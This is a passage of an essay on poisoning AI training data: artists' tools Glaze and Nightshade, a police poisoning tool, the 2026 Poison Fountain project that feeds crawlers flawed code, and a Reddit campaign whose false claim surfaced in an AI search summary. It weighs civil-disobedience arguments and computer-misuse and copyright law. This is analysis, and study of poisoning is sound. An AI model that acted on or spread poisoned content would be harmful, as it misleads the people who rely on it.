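The hot sauce comparison fits Glaze better than Nightshade. Glaze mostly affects someone who tries to imitate the artist, much as hot sauce affects the thief. Nightshade also harms other customers of the company that trained the model, who may not know where its training pictures came from. The comparison also assumes a theft, but the company may have done nothing unlawful if the law allows it to train on a public picture and the artist has not opted out.

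An artist has a stronger case for using Nightshade after posting a clear opt-out that crawlers can read. A company that then scrapes the artist's pictures was warned and could have avoided the poison by skipping them. Disclosing the poison also helps deter scraping, because a company cannot be deterred by poison it does not expect. The artist can announce that a site contains poisoned pictures without saying which ones.

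Police as well as activists see a use for altering pictures to obstruct AI. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a tool that the police are developing with the university to make it harder for criminals to turn people's photographs into deepfakes or abuse material. This gives the technique some official approval, but for a purpose few people would dispute.

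### The 2026 movement and civil disobedience

Other groups now want to damage AI models in general. Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to an almost endless supply of code with logic errors (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

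A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI systems had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, and for a time the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo stated this as fact. The summary probably picked up the posts through a live search. If so, nobody had poisoned a model's training data, and correcting the sources was enough to fix the answer. Reddit took no action because it considers the group clearly satirical.

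These campaigns are harder to justify than cloaking because their members are not protecting particular works of their own, and because false statements or faulty code can mislead people as well as models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage to organisations that rely on AI, such as hospitals and banks.

In April 2026 three academics at Monash University argued in The Conversation, in an article republished by Stuff (2026), that data poisoning can be a form of civil disobedience. They place it in a tradition that includes Rosa Parks and the farm workers who broke machinery, and cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought civil disobedience could help keep a constitutional system stable. They argue that if AI companies threaten people's privacy, copyright or work with the state's approval, poisoning may be justified even where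 it is illegal. They concede that poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist, because people trust AI too much.

Rawls's account of civil disobedience doesn't fit this defence well, because it requires a public act and he expected people who break the law to accept the legal consequences. Parks, for example, refused to give up her seat in front of everyone on the bus. Someone who posts poisoned images anonymously and hopes that no one will notice is doing something closer to covert sabotage. Some philosophers defend covert resistance too, but they need a different argument. Artists who lawfully alter their own pictures with Glaze hardly need a defence based on civil disobedience.

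### Computer-misuse law, terms of service and the EU AI Act

The law on poisoning by individuals is largely untested. HubSpot found no direct precedent, and in 2026 the Monash academics still called the law unclear, although they think American or British computer-misuse law could apply.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or the reliability of data. An artist could argue that they only published a picture, and that the company's crawler took it. A prosecutor could reply that Nightshade is designed to corrupt models. Intent would be easier to prove against Poison Fountain, given what its website says, and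 harder against someone who uses Glaze to protect a style.

The Monash academics also expect interfering with a model to breach the AI company's terms of service. But those terms are a contract, and an artist who has never used the company's products has normally not agreed to them. The terms of the site where the artist posts the picture are more likely to apply.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to take measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, but this duty does not make poisoning by an artist a crime. The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect machine-readable opt-outs. Respecting them is therefore no longer purely voluntary for these companies in the EU, which weakens the first step of the deterrence argument, although an artist still has to find out that a company broke the rule.

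Opt-outs that name particular crawlers work only if crawlers identify themselves, and American law is unsettled on whether they must. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent whose developer had chosen not to identify it as AI.

### What copyright rulings change

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on the use of books to train language models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that the training was fair use, which needs no licence, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because the models' output could flood the market for the originals. That reasoning might help illustrators who can show that they are losing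 commissions to imitations.

In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model does not store them. In December a Hamburg appeals court ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION. The website of the photographer's picture agency had prohibited automated downloading in ordinary language, but the court did not accept this as a machine-readable opt-out by the standards of 2021.

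Liu and colleagues had predicted that rulings in favour of AI companies would increase demand for technical controls, since artists who have no legal remedy after training have more reason to prevent it. But such rulings also make poisoning harder to justify. If a court has held that a company may train on a picture, an artist who poisons it can no longer argue that this harms only companies that use the picture unlawfully.
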